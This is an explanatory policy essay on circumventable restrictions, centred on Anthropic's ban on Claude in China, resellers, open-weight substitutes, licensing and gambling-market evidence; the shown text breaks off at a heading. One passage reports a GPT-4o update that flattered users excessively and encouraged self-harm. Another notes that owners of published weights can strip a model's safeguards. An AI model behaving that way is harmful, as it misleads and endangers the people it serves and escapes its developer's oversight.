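# Governing AI when a restriction is known to be circumventable

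## What a circumventable restriction is

A circumventable restriction is a rule that forbids or limits access to a product, service or information, and that people can get around in ways the rule's makers know about beforehand. Governments have written many such rules, including bans on apps that residents still use through a VPN (virtual private network, a service that makes a user appear to connect from another place), laws against copying films that anyone can copy, and a 1990s requirement to get permission before exporting encryption programs that fit on a floppy disk. AI companies and governments now write similar rules for AI models. The practical question is whether to keep such a rule, replace it with a system of licenses, or drop it once everyone concerned knows that people can get around it.

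Anthropic's restriction on Claude in China is a useful example. Anthropic, an American company, develops Claude, a family of AI models that customers reach over the internet, and does not offer it in China. Its commercial terms hold every customer to its policy on supported countries. Customers in Russia, North Korea and Iran are also excluded, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported in 2025. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, regardless of what its leaders want, and that such a company could use Claude to build things that end up serving the military, or to develop a competing model. The sanction for breaking this company rule is the loss of an account. Governments face the same choice with heavier sanctions available, as the US government did with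 its June 2026 order on Anthropic's models.

Someone in Beijing who wants Claude anyway can buy access from a reseller. According to The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one office building in the city's Haidian District resell access. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays a South Korean newspaper's figure of tens of thousands of resellers nationwide, whose buyers include scholars and engineers who prefer Claude to domestic models for writing code. These figures show that a market exists but are weak evidence of its size, because the count of six comes from one occupant of the building and the national figure is second-hand.

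The same person could also download a similar model instead of using Claude. In November 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI put the files of its best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face for anyone to run independently (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared models on a common index of test scores and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a version of Claude released 64 days earlier.

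### Three ways a rule leaks

Buying from the reseller is circumvention because the buyer reaches the restricted thing itself, Claude, by a route the rule did not close. Companies do this as well as individuals. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 announcement that Chinese companies kept getting access through subsidiaries in other countries, and it responded by rewriting the rule. It now also bars any organization more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from a closed region, wherever that organization operates. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, describes a further step, more effort to detect indirect access. The remedy for circumvention is to keep finding open routes and closing them.

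Downloading Kimi is an example of substitution, which means switching from the restricted thing to a similar one that the rule does not cover or reach. It breaks none of Anthropic's terms, so better detection at Anthropic would not prevent it. Rivals may even organize the switch. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that when OpenAI restricted access for developers in China, the Chinese company Alibaba ran a migration program that offered them free usage and low prices on its own model. To stop substitution, a rule-maker has to extend the rule to the substitute, which usually means persuading another government to adopt it. If that fails, the rule-maker can try to stay far enough ahead that the substitute remains a poor one.

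Supplier noncompliance occurs when a provider refuses to apply the rule, so its users don't need to evade it. An app store that keeps offering a banned app is one example. In the Claude case, it would happen if a cloud company that resells Claude knowingly kept serving Chinese-owned firms. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic had not said how it would enforce the ownership rule with global cloud resellers. Because users aren't evading anything, pursuing them is pointless. The rule-maker has to put pressure on the supplier, through fines or the loss of a contract, or on the banks and hosting companies the supplier depends on. Policy writers call a supplier or intermediary a chokepoint if most access passes through it and a rule can bind it. A supplier with no assets or partners in the rule-maker's country may offer no chokepoint.

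Distinguishing these routes matters because a remedy for one can look like a success when people have started to take another. If Claude traffic from China fell next month, Anthropic's detection might be working, or the engineers might have switched to Kimi.

Circumventing a restriction on one model can also improve the substitutes for it. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If the accusation is right, closing the accounts afterwards does not undo those improvements.

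### How leaky is leaky

Restrictions are circumventable to different degrees. At one end, a rule stops nobody, because everyone who wants the restricted thing has another route that is just as easy. Further along, a rule stops most people through friction, which is the time, money, skill or risk it adds to getting the thing. Someone who would have tried Claude out of curiosity may not bother to find a reseller, pay one, and risk soon losing the account.

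A rule can also stop most people but miss the ones it was written for, and a simple count hides this. Suppose 1,000 people want access and the rule-maker is worried about ten of them. A rule that turns away 950 has a success rate of 95 percent, but if the ten are among the 50 who get through, it has failed at its purpose and inconvenienced 950 harmless people. This is plausible because the people a rule targets often have the most money and the strongest motive to get around it. Chang names ByteDance and Ant Group, two of China's largest technology companies, among those reported to have worked around Anthropic's restrictions through overseas entities and cloud services. The ownership rule was meant to exclude companies like these, but a student with no foreign bank card is much easier to keep out.

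Even a determined evader may get less than an ordinary customer. Access through a reseller can end suddenly mid-project, and a company may hesitate to build a product on it. So a rule that doesn't block access completely may still limit how much an evader uses the AI, or for how long.

Substitution also comes in degrees. The Kimi files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed, and a single machine with consumer graphics cards can hardly run them (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Most people who want to use Kimi will therefore depend on someone with a lot of hardware. Its quality as a replacement also varies with the job. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents at a computer's command line, Kimi scored 65.7 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4. On a ranking based on more than 17,500 working sessions with real users, Kimi came first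 among downloadable models but thirteenth overall.

Estimates of the delay differ as well. Raschka found that several leading downloadable models were two to six months behind at release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can finish. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cited older estimates of six to twelve months. These are all averages or snapshots, and the gap also widens between releases. Kimi's had grown from 64 days to 93 by December 3, only because a month had passed.

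### Hosted models and published weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that make it work. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so where the weights are held determines who can withdraw access to it.

Claude is a hosted model, meaning users reach it over the internet while the developer keeps the weights. Because requests run on machines that Anthropic or its cloud partners control, the developer can check who is asking, watch for misuse, put filters around the model, or stop answering. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which would also include the training data and code. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the usual definition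 of open source requires. The missing recipe hardly matters for a restriction, since the weights alone are enough to run the model.

Casper and colleagues use OpenAI to show the difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. After outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous one. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people now download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI can't withdraw that model in the same way. Deleting its own page would make the model somewhat harder for new users to get, but existing copies would still work and their owners could share them. Owners can also turn off any filters that came with the files, or retrain the model to remove its built-in safeguards.

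Withdrawing hosted access is a real but imprecise power. According to *Claude封号简史*, a short history of Claude account bans (袁, 2026), Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 for violations of every kind. Users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, about one in ten. 袁 also describes a user in mainland China who had prepared for more than a year to lose his account over his location, at first writing to Claude only in English. He then lost it because the system wrongly identified him as a minor. Closing an account also stops only future use and doesn't recover what the user has already taken, such as a finished program or outputs for distillation.

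### Keep, license or drop

Keeping the rule means leaving the prohibition in place and accepting that some people will get past it, on the grounds that partial prevention is worth having. Regulators can still take further action, as the ownership rule shows.

Licensing replaces a general prohibition with permission for named or qualifying users. The permission comes with conditions, and the rule-maker can withdraw it. For example, Anthropic might admit Chinese hospitals and universities that prove who they are and agree to monitoring. An export control is a government form of licensing that requires official permission before an item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. The United States required this for some model weights in January 2025. A licensing system can be generous, or so strict that it works as a ban.

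Dropping the rule means opening access to everyone on the ordinary terms, while other laws stay in force. If Anthropic opened Claude to China, it could still close the account of anyone who used it for an attack, and could reassign the staff who now look for disguised customers to finding those attackers.

Mixtures of these are common. One is a ban with exemptions. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers to resell its services "except as expressly approved by Anthropic", which adds a small licensing system to the ban. A rule-maker can also apply a ban to only one group, or set a date on which it lapses. In a staged release of an open-weight model, the developer first gives partial access, looks for uses it did not expect, and changes its safeguards or plans before deciding whether to publish the weights. The order matters because a developer can later narrow access to a hosted model,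 but not to weights it has published.

### Where the options part

People who disagree about a circumventable restriction often agree that some people will get around it. They disagree about four questions, on which there is measured evidence from three older fields: app bans, anti-piracy enforcement, and the encryption export controls of the 1990s.

The case for keeping the rule assumes that friction will turn away enough people, or the right ones. Whether it does depends on which uses the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose every engineer who gives up on Claude switches to Kimi. The rule has worked if the worry is Chinese companies harvesting Claude's outputs, but it has achieved very little if the worry is what an army could do with any good coding model.

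*Does it change norms?* A rule may have signal value, which is the effect of declaring conduct wrong or dangerous, apart from any access the rule blocks. A university might refuse to pay a reseller because the purchase breaks the terms, even though nobody would catch it. But if everyone can see that a prohibition is being ignored, people could also take the next one less seriously, and someone who expects that will be more inclined to drop the current one.

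Licensing depends heavily on whether lawful supply draws evaders in. An engineer who now pays a reseller might prefer to pay Anthropic for an account that will still work in a month, or she might stay with the reseller because it is cheaper and doesn't ask for identification. A company that expects to be refused a license has no reason to apply, so even a popular licensing system could fail to draw in the most worrying evaders.

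Trade lawyers use the term "foreign availability" for the existence of an equivalent product outside the rule-maker's jurisdiction. When there is one, the restricted supplier loses customers to a foreign competitor, which gains money to improve its product. Fortune (2026) carried a warning that foreign customers might move toward homegrown models because of the June order. Enforcement also costs money. In the first nine months of 2026, 5 to 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it later found in breach of its policies or terms, which 袁 calculates as $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion. That includes breaches of all kinds, not just access from China, and the filing behind the figure doesn't show how much of that revenue a perfectly enforced regional rule would have cost.

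## The case for keeping a rule that leaks

The classic defense of leaky rules dates from the 1990s, when many lawyers and programmers believed that no country could enforce its laws on the internet. A publisher could move a website abroad, and a reader could disguise where she was. In *Against Cyberanarchy*, Goldsmith (1998) replied to these "regulation skeptics", as he called them, that governments had faced the problem before. Radio Free Europe, for example, broadcast into the Soviet Union from western Europe, beyond the reach of Soviet law. Governments that faced foreign broadcasters had instead acted on people and equipment at home, with varying success. By Goldsmith's test, a rule that some people get around can still succeed if it makes an activity difficult or expensive enough to keep it at an acceptable level.

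Lawrence Lessig, another American law professor, made the same point in his 1999 book *Code*. In the revised edition, *Code v2* (2006), he wrote, "Locks can be picked, but that does not mean locks are useless."

Goldsmith's and Lessig's work supports the claim that a leaky rule can have large effects, but neither man was recommending restrictions. Goldsmith set aside whether regulating the internet was a good idea, and Lessig wrote partly to warn readers how much control governments and companies could gain over it. Someone who wants to keep a particular rule still has to show that its effects are worth having.

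### Whom friction stops

The economist Gary Becker supplied a way to work out who will give up when access gets harder. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offense when she expects to gain more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. For someone who treats a one-in-100 chance of losing $200 as equivalent to losing $2, the condition for evading a restriction is:

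*v* > *c* + *pF*

Here *v* is how much more access is worth to her than her best lawful option, because Becker compared an offense with the offender's alternatives. The cost of evading the rule is *c*, the chance of punishment is *p* and the penalty is *F*. An engineer who finds Kimi nearly as good as Claude has a low *v* for Claude, however much she depends on AI. Becker had no separate term for *c*, but one is useful because every evader incurs *c*, while only those who are caught incur *F*.

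Suppose that reaching Claude from China costs an extra $10 a month in fees and trouble, and that each month brings a one-in-100 chance of losing an account with $200 of credit and unfinished work in it. Evading the rule then costs $12 a month. Take 1,000 students who are mostly curious and 1,000 engineers who mostly rely on Claude for their jobs, with these invented values:

| Monthly value of access (*v*) | Students | Engineers |
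|---|---|---|
| $5 | 600 | 50 |
| $15 | 250 | 150 |
| $50 | 100 | 300 |
| $500 | 50 | 500 |
| **Give up if evading costs $12** | **600** | **50** |
| **Give up if evading costs $22** | **850** | **200** |

When getting around the restriction costs $12, 600 students give up but only 50 engineers do. Adding $10 of friction raises those numbers to 850 students and 200 engineers. With the original friction and the same odds of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $49,000 to stop the engineers who value access at $500, but the only penalty Anthropic can impose is closing an account.

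The number of people who give up also overstates how much the rule prevents. The 600 students who give up at $12 wanted access least, and they account for only about 8 percent of the total value that the 1,000 students place on it. This matters if the people who want access most also do most of the harm.

Defenders can answer that the people who most want access are not necessarily the most dangerous. A state hacking team with its own good tools may get little extra from Claude, so its *v* could be low, while a harmless engineer's is very high. Some misuse is also impulsive, and a person who would ask a model for help with a fraud may not take the time to find a reseller.

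Friction wears off unless someone maintains it. An engineer who sets up a VPN once can use it for a year, so the effort soon comes to very little per month. If the developer keeps finding and closing her accounts, she has to repeat that effort each time. Lessig's version of the argument depends on consistent enforcement: "Tiny controls, consistently enforced, are enough to direct very large animals." He compared most people to cows behind a wire fence. But in *The Laws of Cyberspace* he made an exception for hackers, who can choose whether to obey the limits that software sets on everyone else, so his argument gives little support to a restriction aimed at them.

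Becker also answers the complaint that any rule with evaders has failed. He asked how many offenses a society should permit, and looked for the number that minimizes the total of the damage from offenses, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the cost of punishing them. That number can be above zero, because catching the last few offenders may cost more than the damage they do. But he measures damage as the harm to others minus the offender's gain, so the benefit lost by a student who gives up Claude but would have done no harm with it counts against the rule.

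### Signals to users, firms and governments

Fear of punishment explains only part of why people obey laws, and Rasmusen (2015), in *Law, Coercion, and Expression*, questioned whether it is even the typical reason. Sunstein (1996), in *On the Expressive Function of Law*, argued that what lawmakers say by passing a law makes most sense as a way to change social norms. Robert Cooter's *Expressive Law and Economics* (1998) adds that a law can tip a group from one norm to another without changing any member's values.

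*A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) describes one way a rule could change behavior without a penalty. In a country with no custom about which side of the road to drive on, the government announces "Drive on the right" and attaches no penalty. People may well comply, because each driver expects the others to follow the announcement and nobody wants a collision. The announcement creates a focal point, an option that stands out enough for people to converge on it.

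McAdams argued that focal points also work where people's interests partly conflict. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, tested this with a game in which each player wants the other to back down and both do worst if neither does. When a third party's message highlighted one outcome, the players tended to reach it, even when they could see that a random device had picked the message. A human messenger had more influence than the device only when the experimenters had chosen that person on merit. These were messages in an experiment, so the result is only indirect evidence about laws.

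Focal points probably have little effect on individual users of an AI model. An engineer in Beijing gets the same code from Claude whether or not her neighbor has an account, so she has nothing to coordinate. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *Why Do People Obey the Law?*, McAdams accepted this limit, saying that people whose best choice doesn't depend on what others do still need sanctions, or a belief that the law is legitimate, to obey the law.

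A rule can still give such a person information. In McAdams's example, a new smoking ban may reveal that public disapproval is growing and that lawmakers now think smoke is harmful, and either can change behavior. A ban on reselling Claude might similarly make the engineer wonder what a reseller does with the code she sends. Her reaction will depend partly on the people around her, since Nadler (2017) argues in *Expressive Law, Social Norms, and Social Groups* that social groups shape how people respond to law. A warning from an American company may have little influence among Chinese engineers. Norms can also defeat a domestic law. Sunstein reports in *Norms Can Be More Powerful Than Law* that only about one in four Australians aged 14 and 15 comply with their country's social media ban.

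Norms also affect the chance of punishment. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*, by Acemoglu and Jackson, models a society in which the authorities detect offenses partly through private cooperation and whistle-blowing. An engineer's colleagues may report her for buying from a reseller if they think it is wrong, but they won't if they all buy from the same reseller.

A leaky rule is more likely to work on firms that want to obey the law. Suppose two cloud companies would each turn away a customer with military links if they expected the other to do the same, but neither wants to lose the sale to a rival. A public rule gives each company a reason to expect the other to refuse. This doesn't work if one of them would take the customer regardless, because only the threat of a penalty would make that company refuse. It also fails if nobody expects others to comply. In a review of McAdams's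 later book, Gulati noted that a driver who came to a full stop at a stop sign in his hometown in India would probably cause an accident.

A law's severity also conveys information. Bénabou and Tirole (2026), in *Laws and Norms*, find that lawmakers should toughen a law when it signals how much an activity harms others, and soften it when it signals how willing people are to contribute to the public good. They recommend softening because a harsh law can suggest that most people won't cooperate voluntarily, which makes cooperation look less normal. People could read an AI restriction either way. A university laboratory might infer from heavy penalties that the models are dangerous, or from repeated announcements of mass account closures that everyone else already has an account.

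A government that asks its allies to restrict AI exports has a weak argument if its own companies sell freely. Accepting lost sales at home gives those allies some evidence that it takes the danger seriously, although they may suspect it of protecting a commercial lead. A criminal ban also matters for extradition. As Goldsmith explains, extradition treaties generally require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A government that repeals its ban can therefore no longer have offenders extradited for that conduct, even from countries that have kept their own bans.

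### The legal hook on companies

A law that individuals ignore can still bind the organizations they depend on. On Goldsmith's account, a country can generally enforce its laws only against people who are present or have assets there, people it can extradite, and people against whom it can get a judgment that a foreign court will enforce. Most individuals who break a country's rules from abroad fall into none of these groups, but banks, internet providers and large employers often have offices, money and managers within its reach.

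Governments were already trying in 1998 to make it harder for residents to deal with foreign suppliers beyond the government's reach. Goldsmith cites a German law that made internet providers liable if they knowingly offered a venue for illegal content and failed to use reasonable means to block it. A bill in the US Congress would have let the government order providers to cut off illegal gambling sites. He also mentions rules for the hardware and software that receive foreign content, and for the financial companies that handle payments.

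Lessig says such companies comply because they are few and in business to make money, so most won't bear large costs for a principle. His main example is the American encryption rules of the 1990s. Programmers could easily get strong encryption online, but Netscape and IBM wouldn't build and sell software that violated US regulations.

A rule that can be circumvented can still deter companies more than individuals. Suppose a cloud company could earn $1 million from a forbidden customer but faces a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine. The expected penalty is $5 million, so the company refuses the customer. A student using a VPN is much less likely to be caught and has far less to lose.

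A rule that binds companies matters most when the feared use requires an organization. An engineer can use Claude to fix her own code through an account bought from a reseller. Her employer would find it much harder to build a product on hundreds of such accounts, because it couldn't sign a support contract and might have to explain the accounts to an auditor. So a rule could fail to stop individuals from using Claude and still limit its use in large commercial systems.

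A rule's power over intermediaries depends on who made it. Anthropic's terms don't bind a bank that handles a reseller's payments, because the bank never agreed to them, but a statute could. This gives defenders a reason to keep a law even if the government doesn't intend to pursue individual users. Similarly, a government could regulate companies that run open-weight models as large as Kimi for others, provided those companies have assets in its territory.

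The reports about ByteDance and Ant Group suggest that size alone doesn't make a company comply. The company also has to own something the rule-maker can take away, and value it more than the access. Goldsmith and Tim Wu later expanded the general argument into a book. In *Enforcing Law Online*, Kerr (2007) found the argument persuasive but thought internet regulation was more complicated in practice than the book suggested.

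Pressure on companies also works for rules that many people want to fail. Lessig describes how Google agreed to omit sites from its Chinese search results if the Chinese government wanted them blocked, as a condition of being in that market. The pressure can also fall on someone who couldn't have complied. In 1998 a German court convicted a CompuServe executive over illegal material available through the online service. By the end of the trial, Goldsmith notes, even the prosecution wanted an acquittal, because CompuServe had lacked the technical means to block the material when the charges were brought. An appeal court overturned the conviction the following year.

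### Symbolic rules and selective enforcement

Critics of leaky rules worry that lawmakers will pass a ban, claim to have dealt with the problem and neglect measures that would do more good, such as helping hospitals fix software that attackers could exploit with AI. Sunstein defended expressive laws but held that lawmakers shouldn't enact one that has bad consequences, even if it seems reasonable or noble.

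The worry is most serious when the ban and the better measure compete for the same money, staff or political attention. It is less serious where companies pay most of the compliance costs, because a bank's compliance staff, for example, would not otherwise have been fixing a hospital's software. The effect on political attention is harder to judge, since nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the ban. Supporters can at least say which harm they expect the ban to reduce and what evidence would show that it hadn't, and if they can't, the critics are probably right.

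Rare enforcement also creates a danger of selective punishment. If thousands of people break a rule and officials punish a handful, they may pick a journalist who has annoyed them or a competitor of a company they like.

Becker's model shows why a government might end up there. Only the product *pF* matters to risk-neutral offenders. Catching people is expensive, so the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few very heavily. In the example above, 400 students keep evading the rule with a one in 100 chance of being caught each month, so about four of them lose their accounts each month. If the chance were one in 10,000 and the penalty $20,000, the expected penalty would still be $2 a month, but the government would punish only one student roughly every two years, and she could reasonably object to being singled out.

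This policy may also deter less than the arithmetic implies. Becker cites studies of seven serious crimes in the United States that found the number of offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment.

Defenders can avoid much of this problem by making evasion harder and placing duties on companies, while leaving individual users alone. When a bank stops processing payments to a reseller, evasion gets harder for all the reseller's customers, and no official has to choose among them. The burden is still uneven, because a student has fewer other ways to pay than a company with a foreign subsidiary. Officials can also single out companies if a rule is so broad that most cloud providers have broken it at some point. Narrow duties and a published scale of penalties would limit that discretion and let a company that thought it had been treated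 unfairly compare its fine with others.

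## The case for replacing a ban with licensing

People who evade a ban try to hide from whoever enforces it. When an engineer in Beijing buys Claude from a reseller, Anthropic sees at most an account in someone else's name. If Anthropic licensed her instead, it would know who she was and could keep records of what she did, set conditions on her use, and withdraw her access if she broke them. Supporters of licensing think this is more useful than a ban she would ignore.

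Dutch gambling law shows how much a regulator can learn from licensing. Companies have been able to get a license to offer online gambling in the Netherlands since October 2021, and licensees must store pseudonymized betting data in a vault. The gambling regulator used this data and licensees' own reports to calculate that the median licensed account lost €47 a month (Kansspelautoriteit, *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen Voorjaar 2026*, 2026). It has no such records for unlicensed sites, so it estimates their revenue from how often people search for them on Google. It had to discard the figures for three operators because it suspected them of manipulating the searches.

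Licensees also have to help the regulator enforce the rules. Before admitting a customer, a Dutch operator must check a register of people barred from gambling, most of whom signed up themselves. It must also report customers whose gambling looks harmful, so that the regulator can consider adding them. In 2025 the regulator told licensees that they were filing few reports. Requests to add people without their consent then rose from 161 in the first half of the year to 442 in the second, mostly because operators filed more.

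Licensees cooperate partly because they have something to lose. Suppose a license is worth $40 a month more to the engineer than her next-best option, and she expects to use it for three years. Losing it would cost her $1,440, without any court having to fine her. She has less to lose if she can easily go back to a reseller, or if Kimi becomes nearly as good as Claude.

### Four forms of license

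An *individual license* gives a named applicant permission after an official has examined the case. Export controls often work this way. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, governments list the controlled items by their technical features. "Catch-all" controls extend the license requirement to unlisted software going to, for example, a chemical weapons program or a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. Examining each case gives officials the most information, but it is slow and expensive.

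Under a *general license*, the government publishes the conditions in advance and anyone who meets them can go ahead, usually with a duty to keep records and report. For example, a cloud company might serve any accredited Chinese hospital and send the authorities a list every quarter. Officials have to check the records afterwards. This is difficult with software because, as SIPRI notes, authorities can't easily see a transfer over the internet and may need digital forensics to prove it happened.

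An *exemption for qualifying users* removes the need to apply for a license. Users decide for themselves whether they qualify, so the burden on them is small, but the regulator learns nothing about them unless it also requires them to report. The United States relaxed its encryption controls partly through a license exception.

*Tiered access* lets different users do different things with the same product. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an American agency, considered this for AI in 2024. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes a system for deciding who may run a model, who may retrain it and who may build it into other products. Some AI companies already give vetted security researchers access that ordinary customers don't get. NTIA also mentions licensing the firms that receive a model's weights,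 but a firm that lost its license could secretly keep a copy of the weights.

Conditions can apply to a company's ownership as well as its conduct. The American law on TikTok, for example, allowed the app to stay if its Chinese owner sold the US business.

### Who applies and who stays outside

With a licensing system in place, someone who wants restricted access can apply, evade the rule or go without. Becker's model can be extended to cover this choice. She prefers a license to evasion when:

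*w* − (*f* + *d* + *s*) > *v* − (*c* + *pF*)

The right side is the gain from evasion, as before. On the left, *w* is the value of licensed access, *f* is the fee, *d* is the loss from waiting, and *s* is the burden of scrutiny, such as proving her identity and letting someone keep her logs. If neither side is above zero, she neither gets a license nor evades the restriction.

In the earlier example, evasion cost $12 a month. Suppose a license costs the engineer $3 in fees, $2 in delay and $4 in scrutiny, for a total of $9. If both kinds of access are worth the same to her, she applies. A colleague who cares more about privacy puts the scrutiny at $10, which brings his total to $15. He stays with the reseller unless licensed access is worth at least $3 more to him, perhaps because it is more reliable. Someone planning an attack has much more to fear from scrutiny, since an honest application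 would fail and the logs could become evidence.

Enforcement gets easier as harmless people leave the illegal market. Suppose 1,000 people evade a ban and ten of them are dangerous. An investigator who picks an evader at random has a 1 percent chance of finding a dangerous one. If 900 of the harmless people get licenses, only 100 evaders remain and the chance rises to 10 percent. The same staff can also spend ten times as long on each remaining evader. This raises *p*, the chance of punishment, and gives undecided people another reason to apply for a license.

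The process can also reverse. If the regulator raises the fee by $5, the engineer's license costs $14 and she goes back to the reseller. As more people like her return, dangerous evaders become harder to find again. Licensing therefore works only if the legal route is better for most users than the illegal one, after counting fees, delay and scrutiny. The regulator can achieve this by improving the license or making evasion harder.

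### Online gambling in Sweden and the Netherlands

Gambling regulators try to measure the share of gambling that goes to licensed operators, which they call "channelization". They can calculate it from the number of players or from the amount players stake minus what they win back.

Sweden opened its online gambling market to licensed competitors in 2019, with a target of 90 percent channelization, the share of gambling, measured by money, that takes place with licensed companies. SBC News' *Swedish inspectorate views casino as weakest link of channelisation* (2025) reported that the target was still unmet for 2024. The Swedish regulator Spelinspektionen's *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026) says that channelization in the competitive part of the market was well under 50 percent before the reform. It was 86 percent in 2023, 85 percent in 2024 and 84 percent in 2025.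 Some of the initial increase may have happened without any gambler changing sites, because a foreign company that got a Swedish license could bring its existing customers with it.

The latest figures look similar in the two countries by players, but very different by money:

| Share going to licensed operators | Sweden, 2025 | Netherlands, second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| By players | 94% | 91% or 95% |
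| By money | 84% | 53% |

The two Dutch figures for players differ in how they treat people who use both licensed and unlicensed sites. The revenue figure is less certain. *Dutch regulated gambling captures just 59% of market revenue* (Evans, 2026) reports a newer official estimate of 59 percent for the whole of 2025, up from 54 percent in 2024. The increase probably reflects a change in data or method, because the regulator's earlier estimates for the two halves of 2025 were 56 and 53 percent. The government also describes the overall picture as unchanged in its covering letter, reproduced in 1848.nl's *Monitoringsrapportage online kansspelen najaar 2026 en Deelname aan kansspelen in Caribisch Nederland* (2026).

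On either estimate, a small group of Dutch gamblers seems to account for a large part of the money lost. In an average month of late 2025, about 500,000 people used licensed sites and lost roughly €100 million, or €200 each. About 50,000 used illegal sites, including 20,000 who used both. If licensed operators took 53 percent of the money, users of illegal sites lost nearly €1,800 each there on average, about nine times as much. At 59 percent, they lost about seven times as much. These ratios are rough because the player numbers come from a panel with only about 300 gamblers and the illegal revenue is estimated from Google searches. But they suggest that a licensing system can attract nine in ten users and still miss much of the activity it was meant to control.

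Sweden may have more of the same problem than its figures show. Its licensed share of 84 percent is the average of a survey estimate of 89 percent and a web traffic estimate of 78 percent. The survey asked how much people staked the last time they gambled, and the analysts excluded the top 1 percent of stakes in each part of the market. The traffic estimate assumes that a visit to an unlicensed site brings in as much revenue as a visit to a licensed one. If Swedes also lose far more on unlicensed sites, both methods could overstate the licensed share.

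Swedish channelization also varied by type of gambling. It was 96 percent for betting but 81 percent for online casinos. Some gambling outside the licensed system is lawful because a foreign site that doesn't target Sweden needs no Swedish license (Spelinspektionen, 2025), so playing there is substitution rather than circumvention.

### When limits and taxes tightened

In October 2024 the Netherlands limited online gamblers' net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) to €300 a month for people aged 18 to 23 and €700 for older players, unless they showed that they could afford more. Licensed online revenue fell sharply and then settled at about €100 million a month. The average player on licensed sites lost €160 a month in the first half of 2024 and €124 in the second half of 2025.

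Some of those losses may have moved to illegal sites. The regulator's annual report, Kansspelautoriteit (2026), put licensed sites' share of the money at 51 percent in late 2024 and 49 percent in early 2025, and said the new rules might explain the fall. Evans reports later estimates in which the share rose between 2024 and 2025, so the direction of the change is uncertain. But the panel suggests that more people now gamble only on illegal sites.

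Players also seem to have got around the limits while staying with licensed operators. The average player used 2.8 licensed sites in the second half of 2024 and 3.2 a year later, and the regulator suspects that some opened extra accounts because each account had its own limit. A regulator has a better chance of stopping this than of controlling an illegal site, since it could require licensees to apply a single limit to each player across all their sites.

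The tax on gambling revenue rose soon afterwards, from 30.5 percent to 34.2 percent in January 2025 and 37.8 percent a year later. The government expected an extra €108 million in 2025 but got about €2 million, according to Ministerie van Financiën and Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026). The report found no sign of a strong effect on licensed online revenue, though it couldn't separate the tax's effect from those of the deposit limits and other changes. In the first half of 2026, after the second increase, licensed online revenue rose 11 percent to about €670 million. Evans notes that the football World Cup may have helped.

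The Dutch evidence therefore doesn't show that every added burden drives users away. A tax reaches gamblers only indirectly, for example if operators pay out less in prizes. A deposit limit doesn't affect someone who deposits €50 a month, but it makes a licensed site much less useful to someone who wants to deposit €2,000. An AI license that capped monthly use would likewise give the heaviest users the most reason to return to a reseller.

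### Dangerous users don't apply

Critics object that licensing mostly creates paperwork for harmless people, since criminals and hostile governments won't apply. The Swedish survey gives this objection some support. Among people whose most recent gambling was on an unlicensed site, the most common specific reason was that they had barred themselves from licensed ones. These people had asked for help to stop gambling, so they are the ones the system should protect. However, there were only 53 answers, and 23 percent gave no particular reason.

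Supporters reply that licensing can help even if dangerous users never apply for a license, because it makes them easier to find. But finding an illegal supplier doesn't give a regulator power over it. By April 2026 the Swedish regulator had identified 2,186 unlicensed gambling sites, including 334 that belonged to companies it had formally prohibited from operating in Sweden. Those companies' sites still received more than a third of visits to unlicensed sites in 2025, excluding sites where people bet with video game items.

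Dutch officials have the same difficulty. In September 2026 the gambling regulator threatened the illegal site LuckyGem with penalties of up to €974,000 (Noeken, 2026, *Ksa legt last onder dwangsom op aan LuckyGem*). That month the regulator's chairman, Michel Groothuizen, called it "naïve" to think that a national regulator could beat a cross-border black market (Tupikova, 2026, *KSA Chairman*). He wants Europe to act together (Driessen, 2026, *Groothuizen pleit na commissiedebat voor Europese aanpak illegaal gokken*). A licensing system still needs a chokepoint, such as a bank or hosting company.

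Some dangerous users will apply under another name. A company with overseas entities, like ByteDance or Ant Group, could apply for a license through one of them. Officials therefore have to check who owns the applicant and who will use the product. If they miss the connection, they give a dangerous user better access than a reseller would, though they at least have records to work from when they discover the mistake.

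### Capture, leverage and legitimacy

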